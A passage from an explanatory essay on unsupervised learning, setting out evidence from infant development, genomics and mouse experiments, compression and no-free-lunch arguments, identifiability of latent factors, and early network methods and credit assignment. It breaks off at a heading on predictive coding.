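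LeCun cites how quickly people learn to drive as evidence. In an interview with Lex Fridman, he says that a learner on a cliff road already knows what will happen if she turns the wheel towards the edge. A system that learned only from rewards, with no model of the world, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out. He thinks babies acquire this kind of knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching, because they can hardly act. His 2019 slides include a chart by Emmanuel Dupoux of what infants learn in roughly their first year, including that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported objects fall.

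But the ages at which abilities appear do not show that experience produced them. Teeth, for example, also come in at predictable ages, without any learning.

### What the genes supply

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is not the result of learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt from the start, which leaves almost no time for any learning algorithm to work. Deer mice are a particularly good example because closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups reared by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

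Evolution has a reason to favour abilities that are present at birth. If two species are equally capable as adults, but one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the second species will die before they can breed. Learning is useful when the surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

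Zador acknowledges that people are the awkward case for this argument, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. They seem to combine inheritance and experience much as the fruit-eater does. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see some. But everyone has to learn which face belongs to whom. People are also bad at recognising upside-down faces, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) suggests that this is simply because they rarely see them.

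There is also a limit on how much the genes can specify. Zador calls it the genomic bottleneck, and it comes from comparing two quantities:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.
- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

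The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if every gene did nothing but wire the brain. (Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude".) A bigger genome would not help much. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, and it would still be about 15,000 times too small. Only very simple animals avoid this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 9 bits are enough for each connection, and the list of its roughly 7,000 synapses fits in 8 kilobytes. Its wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

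A genome that cannot list connections can still hold rules for making them. A single rule, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", would wire a grid of any size. Convolutional networks similarly apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. With a 5 × 5 patch and a million positions, 25 numbers determine 25 million connections. This builds in a strong assumption that a dog in the corner of the picture looks like a dog in the middle. Many neuroscientists suspect that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, also consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

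The bottleneck rules out detailed innate knowledge but allows strong innate biases. Genes cannot store a grandmother's face, but they can direct a baby's eyes towards faces and give her a circuit that is good at telling them apart. Zador suspects that the tight limit may be useful, because it favours rules that work for many tasks over ones that suit only a few. His example is that the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing are wired in much the same way.

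In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, Hinton (2005) points out that natural selection gets very little information from each life, because an animal's fitness is a single number. The senses supply far more. At 100,000 bits a second, they would need less than 17 hours to take in as many bits as the genome can hold. He therefore thinks evolution's main contribution was a good learning algorithm, which could search further in one lifetime than evolution had in its whole history.

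The two views are closer than they look, since genes also provide the learning algorithm. They differ over how much else the genes provide. The 17-hour figure exaggerates Hinton's case somewhat, because most of what a child sees in a day repeats what she saw the day before, while natural selection has tested the contents of the genome on an immense number of animals. However, Zador's best examples are colts and spiders, and humans, who take two decades to grow up, probably benefit from the extra time to learn.

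### Mice that ran for nothing

Children get both rewards and exposure, so it is hard to tell by observing them which one they learned from. Experiments with mice can separate the two. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025), mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed textures from photographs, such as leaves or circles. For one group, a sound at a random point in the leaf corridor signalled that water was available, while the circle corridor never had any. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation of water only in the leaf corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but never got water there. A third group ran through corridors with plain gratings on the walls, to control for the effects of running in virtual reality.

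The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time across the visual cortex, before and after training. For each neuron they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ½(σ₁ + σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much that activity varies. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. This threshold is fairly low for a single neuron, but differences of this size are meaningful when measured across tens of thousands of neurons.

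After training, many more neurons in the medial visual areas, towards the middle of the brain, responded differently to leaves and circles. The same happened in the mice that had received no water, but not in the mice that had seen only gratings. In the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, the number of selective neurons hardly changed. Neuroscientists had usually attributed such changes to learning a task, because they accompany better performance. In this experiment, most of the changes appeared even in mice with no task to learn.

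The researchers then tested a harder distinction by adding a second leaf corridor, with a pattern cut from a different part of the same photograph and no water. The task mice licked there too at first, but stopped after about a week of training. Their neurons had come to represent the two leaf patterns more differently. The same change occurred in the mice without rewards, although they gained nothing by telling the patterns apart.

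Rewards did make a difference in the anterior visual areas, nearer the front. In the task mice alone, a group of neurons there became more active as the mouse ran through the leaf corridor and stopped firing when the water came. The activity began several seconds before the first lick, so it probably reflects the expectation of a reward rather than the licking. A mouse learning a task therefore seems to combine general changes that need no reward with a more specific signal that depends on reward.

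If exposure alone changes the brain in useful ways, it should make later learning faster. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 new mice. Eleven spent ten days running through the textured corridors without rewards, seven ran through gratings, and five had no such preparation. All then spent five days on a simplified version of the task. The mice that had already seen the textures told the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, while the others did not. By the fifth day all three groups were doing well.

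The groups were small, but the result is convincing because the grating mice spent just as long in virtual reality and gained no comparable advantage. The comparison also shows that pretraining taught the other mice about the specific textures they would later have to distinguish, and did not make them better learners in general. *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, the laboratory's summary by Zhong, concludes that "most learning is through unsupervised learning". The recordings support that for changes in the visual cortex of adult mice viewing textures, but they don't show how a person learns to read.

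It is also uncertain how far the result applies to human vision. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compares activity in the mouse visual cortex with artificial networks. Networks trained without labels, by learning to match altered versions of the same picture, resemble the mouse cortex much more closely than networks trained with labels do. In primates, earlier work had found that the two kinds of network resembled the visual cortex about equally well. Monkeys get no labels, yet the comparison didn't favor networks trained without them, so this kind of comparison cannot show whether people learn to see without labels.

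### Teachers, rewards and games

Even if children learn to see mostly by looking, other people help them learn much else. Parents point at things and name them in a useful order, teaching "dog" before "spaniel". Social correction can also be subtler than words. Young zebra finches, for example, learn to sing by imitating and by adjusting to how an adult female responds. Hernandez-Garcia quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that people learn more from other people than from any other source.

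Children also get corrections from their own bodies, without an adult telling them what went wrong. A toddler who leans too far falls over, and one who misjudges the distance to a cup misses it. The fall works like a negative reward. The missed cup is much more informative, because it also shows the toddler how far off she was and in which direction.

Another signal is that what a child sees changes slowly. The brown shape in front of her now is almost certainly the same dog as a moment ago, even if it has turned its head, so she can learn that the two views show the same animal. A program that gets photographs in random order doesn't have this signal.

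Children also set themselves goals. Suppose the girl decides to build a tower as high as her knee. No adult has asked for it or offered a prize, but she now cares whether the tower stands, and she learns something about balance each time it falls. This does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of learning. It resembles reinforcement learning, except that she invented the reward, and by choosing a task slightly beyond her ability she also chose what data to collect. Hernandez-Garcia describes this kind of play as critical to cognitive development.

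Adults also seek out supervision. Someone who wants to know the trees in a park can work out a classification alone, but will learn faster with a knowledgeable friend or an app that names plants. Similarly, people learning a foreign language use a dictionary because it is faster than inferring a word's meaning from repeated encounters.

All this help contains a tiny amount of information compared with sensory input, so the counting arguments still hold, but it may be decisive for what people can do. A child could plausibly discover on her own that objects fall, but she would not discover writing or algebra. Whole civilisations took a long time to invent those, and schools teach them in a few years with a modest number of explanations and corrections.

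However, children can learn from other people without labels. Much of the speech a child hears doesn't answer any question she was trying to work out. When she overhears her parents arguing about the shopping, for example, nobody tells her what the sentences mean. Their speech is unlabelled data for her, even though it contains a lot of knowledge that other people have already worked out. So someone can accept Gopnik's view and still think that most human learning is unsupervised.

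### Whether "unsupervised" is the wrong word

Hernandez-Garcia goes further, concluding that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion. The argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible world were equally likely, the girl could learn nothing about the next dog from those she had already seen, and no learning method would do better on average than any other. Learning works only because learners make assumptions that suit the world they are in. Even the simplest unsupervised methods do this, for instance by assuming that things with similar measurements belong together. Hernandez-Garcia counts such prior knowledge as supervision, so on this view evolution is also a form of supervision and the newborn brain is a pretrained model.

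The theorem is sound, but its wording is unhelpful. If every assumption counts as supervision, all learning is supervised and the term no longer distinguishes anything. The worry about AI was that somebody would have to provide the right answers one at a time, and an assumption built into a learner once, by evolution or by an engineer, does not require that. The argument is more useful as a warning about comparisons. A network that starts from random weights has to learn some of what a baby inherits, so comparing the network's millions of training examples with the baby's handful is unfair. Zador makes the same point when he suggests that supervised learning in machines might as well be called "supervised evolution".

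Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that "weakly supervised" is a better term. In 2013 he took part in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a discussion with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, said there that a superintelligence would be very good at forming concepts without supervision. Steinhardt replied that such learning is not really unsupervised, because there is plenty of feedback about concrete things, and it gradually reaches abstract ideas.

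He was talking about machines, but the description also fits children well. A girl who expects a ball to roll uphill soon sees it roll down. No one ever corrects her concept of gravity directly, but she has to use it to predict what balls and cups will do, and those predictions can be wrong.

Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" when a belief is wrong, but that it does not do the same for values. Conventions are similar. If the girl calls dogs "blibs", only other people can show her that she is mistaken, because nothing a dog does will. She may therefore need labels for a small part of what she learns, however much she learns by watching.

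### What the brain is an existence proof of

The human brain proves that a learner can become generally capable when labels make up only a minute fraction of the information it receives. It does not prove that unsupervised learning alone is sufficient for general intelligence, because every capable adult also started with inherited circuits and grew up with rewards, corrections and people to copy.

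The third step of the four-step argument should therefore be only that powerful learning from mostly unlabelled data is possible, given a good starting point and some help. That makes the engineers' task look easier, because they do not need one method that does everything a child does with no teacher. They can build in assumptions, add labels where they are cheap, and use rewards where a program can practise, so they need unsupervised learning only for the large remainder.

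The genome gives another upper limit on what general learning requires. Whatever a baby's brain inherits through her genes has to fit into 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of her body. If engineers could write an equally good starting point, it might be no longer than ordinary software. The comparison is not exact, since a genome needs a living cell to read it, and much of the design may lie in how cells behave. A short program can also be extremely hard to find. But the genome's small size is evidence against the idea that general intelligence requires an enormous store of built-in knowledge that people would have to enter by hand.

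## Why learning without labels was hard to engineer

Before a network can learn from unlabelled photographs, an engineer has to decide what its training should minimise. The choice is easy when the photographs are labelled, because the engineer wants right answers and can train the network to minimise wrong ones. Without labels there are many possible objectives, and they are rarely what anyone wants for their own sake. A network trained on videos today might have to find tumours or steer a car next year, so its training has to prepare it for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

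Rocki mentions the hypothesis that having an objective is the problem, since a learner that follows one too closely may never discover what it leaves out. But Rocki also suggests that a learner with no task given in advance can do no better than observe and learn to predict. Sutskever told Beyer that most of the ideas people were trying in 2015 involved modelling the probability of the data, which is one way to make Rocki's suggestion about prediction precise.

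### Prediction and compression

A density model q gives every possible piece of data x a probability q(x). The data themselves follow some true distribution p(x), which nobody knows. A good model of holiday photographs gives a spaniel on a lawn a far higher probability than a square of random dots. The usual measure of how well q fits is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the data under the model, measured in bits. An outcome's surprisal is one bit if the model gave it a probability of ½, ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, and infinite if it was zero. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution, q, equals the true distribution, p. It then equals the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no learner can remove. In practice, engineers average the surprisal over a large sample.

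For text, the model can predict one letter at a time and add up the surprises. Suppose a text contains only the words "dog" and "cat", run together without spaces, and each word differs from the one before it nine times out of ten. A predictor does better the more of this it has learned:

| What the predictor has learned | Bits per letter | Bits for 3,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 26 letters are equally likely | 4.70 | 14,101 |
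| Only d, o, g, c, a and t occur, equally often | 2.58 | 7,755 |
| How the two words are spelled | 0.33 | 1,000 |
| The words usually alternate | 0.16 | 469 |

A predictor that has learned the spelling scores zero bits on the "o" and "g" after a "d". It scores one bit on the first letter of each word, because it still gives the two possible letters equal odds. Once it has also learned that the words usually alternate, it scores 0.15 bits on that letter nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, an average of 0.47 bits per word. No predictor can do better on average, because the rest is chance. Nobody specified that the text consists of words or that they follow a rule, but the predictor could not get a low score without learning both.

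The same number also measures how small a file one can make from the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection through arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece belonging to the actual letter and divides that piece in the same way, repeating this to the end of the text. A letter with a probability of ½ halves the interval, so specifying a number inside it takes one more binary digit. A letter predicted with certainty leaves the interval unchanged and adds no digits. The length of the finished code is within about two bits of the total surprise, and a decoder with the same predictor can recover the text exactly. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore also minimises the size of the compressed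 file.

This makes prediction look like the right goal, because a learner can compress data only by finding regularities in them. Rocki even equates the ability to predict with understanding. But data have many regularities, and most of the bits may come from ones that nobody cares about.

### Most of a picture is detail

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) shows how the bits divide up in one model of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The model needs 3.75 bits per number. The first 1.78 bits reproduce the photograph with a typical error of less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The other 1.97 bits correct errors too small to see.

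That makes about 11,500 bits per photograph, of which about 6,000 are invisible. A label that picks one of ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits, so telling an ideal model in advance that the photograph shows a dog would save it no more than that. A model could gain just as much by getting 0.03% better at predicting everything else, such as the texture of the grass.

Premkumar (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* about models that generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Much of the information in such a network is about fine texture. Different kinds of objects share much of this texture, so it contributes little to telling them apart.

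A model's score can also be a poor guide to what it produces. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a mixture that draws 1% of its pictures from a good model and 99% from pure noise. The mixture still gives each real photograph at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it. Its score is therefore worse by at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits per photograph, while the scores of different models of CIFAR-10 photographs can differ by thousands of bits. Conversely, a model that stores its training photographs and repeats them with imperceptible noise generates convincing pictures but scores very badly on new photographs.

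The mixture would still be useful for some purposes. If it were used to fill in a gap in a real photograph, the good model would determine nearly the whole answer, because it would assign the visible part a much higher probability than the noise model would. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a model directly on its intended application, which is sensible advice but hard to follow when the model has to handle whatever tasks come up.

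Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested usefulness more directly in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They used a standard technique to split photographs into components, ordered by how much of the variation between pixels each one accounts for. They then trained networks to classify photographs that contained only some of the components. With the top components, which accounted for 90% of the variation, a network classified 45% of the test photographs correctly. With the bottom ones, which accounted for only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) A network that learns to redraw photographs learns the top components first, because they reduce its error the most. If it trains for long enough, it also learns the ones that are more useful for recognising things.

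The mismatch depends on the pictures and on what the network has to redraw. For images without backgrounds, the components that help with redrawing also help with classification. Balestriero and LeCun prove that hiding patches of a picture can make the learned features more useful, whereas adding ordinary random noise to every pixel does not help. So predicting raw data can work, but the engineer has to choose the prediction task well, which is hard without knowing what the features are for.

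### Predicting a representation

When the dog runs behind the sofa, the girl expects a dog to come out, but she has no expectation about the position of each hair. Engineers can try to get the same effect by having a network predict a representation, a short list of numbers that it computes from the picture, and leave the pixels alone. If f is the part of the network that computes the representation, and x and x′ are frames from before and after the sofa, the simplest loss is:

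L = (f(x) − f(x′))²

Suppose f produces a single number, 0.8 for the first frame and 0.6 for the second. The loss is 0.04. If the network now divides all its outputs by ten, the loss falls to 0.0004, although the network has learned nothing about dogs. If it outputs zero for every picture, the loss is zero, a failure researchers call collapse. This cannot happen when the network predicts pixels, because the camera fixes the target and a constant guess would usually be wrong. Here the network produces both the prediction and the target, so it can make them match by giving every picture the same output.

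The remedy is a second requirement. Balestriero and LeCun describe methods with one term that brings the representations of related pictures together and another that keeps all representations from becoming alike. Contrastive methods do this by comparing related pictures with unrelated ones, so the dog's two frames should get similar numbers and a frame of a teapot should get a different one. One could also require each output to vary by a fixed amount across a batch of pictures, so dividing by ten would no longer help.

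However, these terms only require the representations to differ, not to differ in a useful way. If the two frames always have the same lighting, the network could satisfy both requirements by encoding how bright the room is. An engineer can prevent this by randomly changing the brightness of one frame, but then the network learns to ignore brightness, which it would need if the eventual task is to tell day from night. The engineer therefore still has to decide which differences matter for the task.

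### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, imply that even a better method could not do without such decisions. Hernandez-Garcia based the claim that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion on these theorems, and Rocki takes them to show that no completely general-purpose learning algorithm can exist. Whether they amount to a hard barrier depends on exactly what Wolpert and the others proved.

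Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm A is given the correct labels for a sample S that leaves out at least one input, and then predicts the labels of the inputs outside S. Let L(A, f) be the fraction of those predictions that are wrong when f is the true labelling. If every possible f is equally likely, the average of L(A, f) is exactly ½ for every algorithm A.

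Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Someone who always predicts "tasty" is right every time in one history and wrong every time in another. They make one mistake in three histories and two in the other three. Any other rule for predicting from the past gives the same counts, even the perverse rule of always expecting the opposite of what happened the day before. The rules differ only in which histories they do well in.

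The theorem concerns labels, but the oatmeal version works just as well for predicting the next letter of a text, and there is also a version for compression. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the complexity of a file by the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are far fewer short programs than long files, so at most one file in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the file itself. A compressor that shrinks some files has to lengthen others. A small network that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia reduced Wikipedia text to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of photographs.

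These results all assume that every labelling, history or file is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They accept a weaker result that doesn't need it. Any algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. Similarly, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes an algorithm's performance as depending on how well it is aligned with the real world.

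A learner can therefore fail in most conceivable worlds and still do well in this one. Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that the assumptions it needs can be very broad. Real data are highly compressible, and neural networks favour simple patterns even before training. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned rules that worked on new cases, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. This is hard to explain if every kind of problem needs its own designed learner.

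Some assumptions have to be chosen at the start, because evolution and learning from past problems can improve existing assumptions but cannot create them from nothing. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain why in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They imagine creatures that each respond to the numbers 0 to 18 according to a fixed rule, and a world that kills every creature whose response differs from the number it faces. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors respond correctly to those three. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to the next new number, which is no better than chance.

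Real evolution started with more simple rules than complicated ones, because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore think a preference for simplicity is a good start, but they point out that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. They propose favouring explanations that are short given everything the learner already has access to. Engineers can use this preference without knowing why it suits the world, though philosophers may reasonably want a deeper reason.

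### Causes that the data cannot reveal

Researchers often had the more ambitious hope that an unsupervised learner would discover the separate factors behind its data, such as how large a dog appears in a photograph and how bright the light is. Ideally, each number in the learner's representation would stand for one factor. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

Suppose that size s and brightness b are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new quantities:

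u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

These are also independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. One model could generate photographs from s and b. Another could start with u and v, compute size as (u + v)/√2 and brightness as (u − v)/√2, and generate the same photographs equally often. No number of unlabelled photographs in random order can show which pair is real.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version. Let z be a list of two or more independent, continuous factors. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each entry of f(z) changes when any one of the factors does. A method that separates the factors perfectly in one world would therefore mix them up completely in another that produces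 identical data.

Statisticians had long known about the problem, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti recount in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). It can be solved if the data are only weighted sums of the factors and the factors do not follow bell curves. Sums of independent quantities tend to look more like bell curves than the quantities themselves do, so one can find the factors by searching for the combinations of the data that look least like bell curves. This method, called independent component analysis, can separate signals that are mixed together in a set of recordings.

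The trick fails when the factors can combine in arbitrary ways. In 1952, Georges Darmois gave a construction that works much like a growth chart. A puppy's weight depends on its age, but its weight percentile among puppies of the same age does not, so age and percentile are independent. The same construction works from any starting quantity, even a meaningless mixture such as age plus ear length. It always produces a second quantity that is independent of the first and, together with it, fully describes the data, so independence alone cannot identify the true factors.

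Both proofs assume that the data points come in no particular order, that the learner has no other information, and that nothing restricts how the factors produce the data. Real life provides more information. Suppose the girl watches the dog for an hour while clouds pass. The dog's apparent size barely changes from one minute to the next (a correlation of about 1), but the brightness changes a lot (say 0.2). Then u now and v a minute later have a correlation of about 0.4, half the difference between 1 and 0.2, whereas size now and brightness a minute later have none, so the time order rules out u and v as the true factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this kind of information can identify factors even when they combine in complicated ways, including some later proofs that do not require the factors to change at different speeds. A known change of circumstances, such as which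 country the data come from, can serve the same purpose.

Researchers can instead assume limits on how the factors produce the data. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) discusses one such assumption, which needs no extra information about the data, and notes its practical limitations.

Locatello and colleagues say their theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six existing methods on seven collections of images, and tested how well each model separated the known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

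In the same experiments, models with better-separated factors did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task. This is only weak evidence that separation is useless, because the models generally separated the factors poorly. But it is consistent with the example above, where a learner that has u and v can get the size by adding them, and could learn to do so from a few labelled photographs. So a learner can have a useful representation without having identified the true factors, though recovering the factors from more tangled mixtures might be much harder to learn.

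George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) respond to these limits more generally in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*. They accept that no algorithm is efficient at everything, and that each added assumption makes learning easier but reduces the number of problems a learner can solve. General intelligence then requires assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and broad enough to cover what people can do. They regard the brain as proof that such assumptions exist, and recommend studying it to find them. So neither theorem rules out a learner as general as a person, but the brain's existence again doesn't show how to build one. Researchers had chosen the assumptions in existing methods as much for mathematical convenience as for realism.

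### What people tried before about 2015

The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1985, was an early attempt to learn a probability distribution with a neural network. Its units are either on or off, and some of them represent the data while others are hidden. Every pattern of activity s has an energy E(s), which depends on the weights, and the network visits patterns with probability

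q(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E(s)) over all possible patterns. Training compares two situations. In one, the data hold the visible units fixed. In the other, the network runs freely. If the units for "ear" and "tail" are on together 40% of the time with real data but only 25% of the time when the network runs freely, the weight between them rises in proportion to the difference of 0.15. The rule is elegant because each connection needs to know only about the two units it joins.

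The free-running phase was the hard part. A network of just 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, far too many to sum over to find Z. Theis and colleagues still listed such constants among the main obstacles in 2015. The network instead has to estimate the averages by moving randomly from one pattern to another, which can take a very long time and gives noisy results. Restricted Boltzmann machines made this easier by allowing connections only between a visible layer and a hidden layer, so that the network can update a whole layer at a time. In 2002 Hinton introduced a shortcut that stops after a few such updates. It was fast enough to be useful, but it no longer followed the true slope of the cross-entropy.

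Autoencoders, which also date from the 1980s, avoid the sum over patterns. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into a short code, and another, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the code. Backpropagation can train both together, with the picture as the target. If the code were as long as the picture, the network could just copy its input, so engineers make the code shorter, or damage the input and train the network to restore the original. When the encoder and decoder can only form weighted sums, the best autoencoder finds the same top components that Balestriero and LeCun found unhelpful for recognition. More layers allow better codes, but training still favours codes that reduce the pixel error.

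Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published the wake-sleep algorithm in 1995. It uses separate connections for recognising causes and for generating data from them. In the wake phase, the recognition connections infer hidden causes for a real picture, and the generative connections learn to reproduce the picture from those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative connections generate a picture, and the recognition connections learn to recover its causes. Since those causes came from the network itself, the right answers are already known and nobody has to label the picture.

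However, early in training the invented pictures look nothing like real ones, so the recognition connections are trained on unrealistic examples. These connections also estimate the probability of each cause separately. If a dark patch on the lawn could be either a dog or a shadow, evidence for the dog should make the shadow less likely, but separate estimates cannot capture this. The two phases therefore do not reduce the same loss, and the algorithm can end up with a poor model.

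In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to build deep networks one layer at a time. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on the pictures, then used the activity of its hidden units as the data for a second machine, and so on. They could then use labels to adjust the whole stack. Bengio's group soon did much the same with autoencoders. This work revived interest in deep networks, which were hard to train at the time, because it gave them much better starting weights than random ones.

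The weakness of layer-by-layer training was that each layer learned to model the layer below without any information about what the layers above would need. If the first layer used its capacity on the texture of the grass, the later ones had to work with that. Meanwhile, researchers found better random starting weights and simpler units that made deep networks easier to train directly. They also had faster processors and far more labelled pictures. Sutskever told Beyer that layer-by-layer training was extremely popular when he began his doctorate, shortly before deep learning took off. Working on a different training method with James Martens convinced him that a very large, deep network with enough data would almost necessarily succeed without it. For most tasks where people could afford the labels, the unsupervised stage had become unnecessary.

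## How networks with feedback connections can learn

Once engineers have chosen what a network should minimise, they can tell when it is wrong, but not which of its connections to change. *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay, gives the example of a monkey that mistakes a stick for a snake. The monkey may be too ready to treat long things as snakes, be bad at telling wood from skin, or have mistaken a bump for an eye. Credit assignment means working out how much each connection contributed to an error, and engineers do it with backpropagation. It is unclear whether a brain could do the same, although it has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

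### A chain with two weights

The smallest network with this problem is a chain, in which an input x feeds a hidden unit h and the hidden unit feeds an output y:

h = w₁x and y = w₂h

Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so that h = 0.5 and y = 1. The target is 0 and the loss is ½y², so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 1.

The slope for w₂ is that error times the activity of the hidden unit, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A change in w₁ reaches the output only through w₂, which doubles it, so the slope for w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers w₂ to 1.95 and w₁ to 0.3, and the output falls from 1 to 0.585.

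The 2 in the slope for w₁ is the weight w₂. Feedback alignment replaces it with a fixed random number b, but only in the backward pass. If b = 0.5, the slope for w₁ is 0.5 instead of 2, so w₁ falls only to 0.45 and the output to 0.88. The network still improves, but more slowly. If b = −1, w₁ rises to 0.6 and the output worsens to 1.17.

The chain recovers if training continues with b = −1. w₁ keeps growing, but w₂ still gets its correct slope, which increases as the hidden unit becomes more active. The output peaks at 1.74 after five steps and is below 0.1 after fifteen, by which time w₂ has fallen almost to zero. If the target had been −1, w₂ would have continued to about −0.4. It would then have had the same sign as b, so the random feedback would have changed w₁ in the right direction.

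Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues reported this effect in larger networks in 2016. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the forward weights come to partly match the random ones. The updates then tend to reduce the loss, although they do not follow its exact slope. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) finds that the weights align only if the error signals vary in many independent directions.

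### Why a brain might be unable to backpropagate

A synapse can respond to the two cells it joins and perhaps to chemicals that spread through the tissue, but it has no direct access to the strength of another synapse several cells further on. Backpropagation needs that access, since the slope for w₁ depends on w₂.

A second set of connections could carry the errors back, but each would have to be as strong as the forward connection it mirrors, even as that one changes. This is called the weight transport problem. *Brains and backprop* recounts that it led Hinton to give up on backpropagation in the brain for a decade, until Lillicrap's result showed that the match need not be exact.

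Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation calculates all the activities first and stores them while the errors travel back, but a brain keeps receiving new sights and sounds. Its cells would have to represent both what they detect and how wrong they are. Hinton suggested that a cell's level of activity could represent the feature and the rate at which that level changes could represent the error. The essay mentions some evidence against this. Some patients with brain damage can recognise that a car has been in two places but cannot see it move, so different cells may handle a feature and its changes.

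*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) lists much the same obstacles for computer chips without a central controller: errors that cross the whole system, separate phases and centralised memory.

Networks with loops make the storage problem worse. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats each trip round the loop as another layer. A girl might realise at the end of a ten-second sentence that she misunderstood its first word. To learn from the mistake this way, a brain that updated 100 times a second would have to store 1,000 complete patterns of activity and go through them in reverse.

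The lack of labels is not one of the obstacles, since engineers already use backpropagation to train networks on unlabelled text.

It is still uncertain how brains learn. Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, wrote that there was no evidence of any mechanism in the sensory cortex that could do the job of backpropagation. There is much better evidence for Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. In one experiment they review, researchers repeatedly showed awake mice a pattern at one location while using light to make a single cell in the visual cortex fire. Synapses from cells that responded to that location grew, others shrank, and the cell came to respond strongly to that location. A rule like this needs no error signal, but without one it cannot take account of whether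 a change will help cells at later stages of processing.

### Predictive coding

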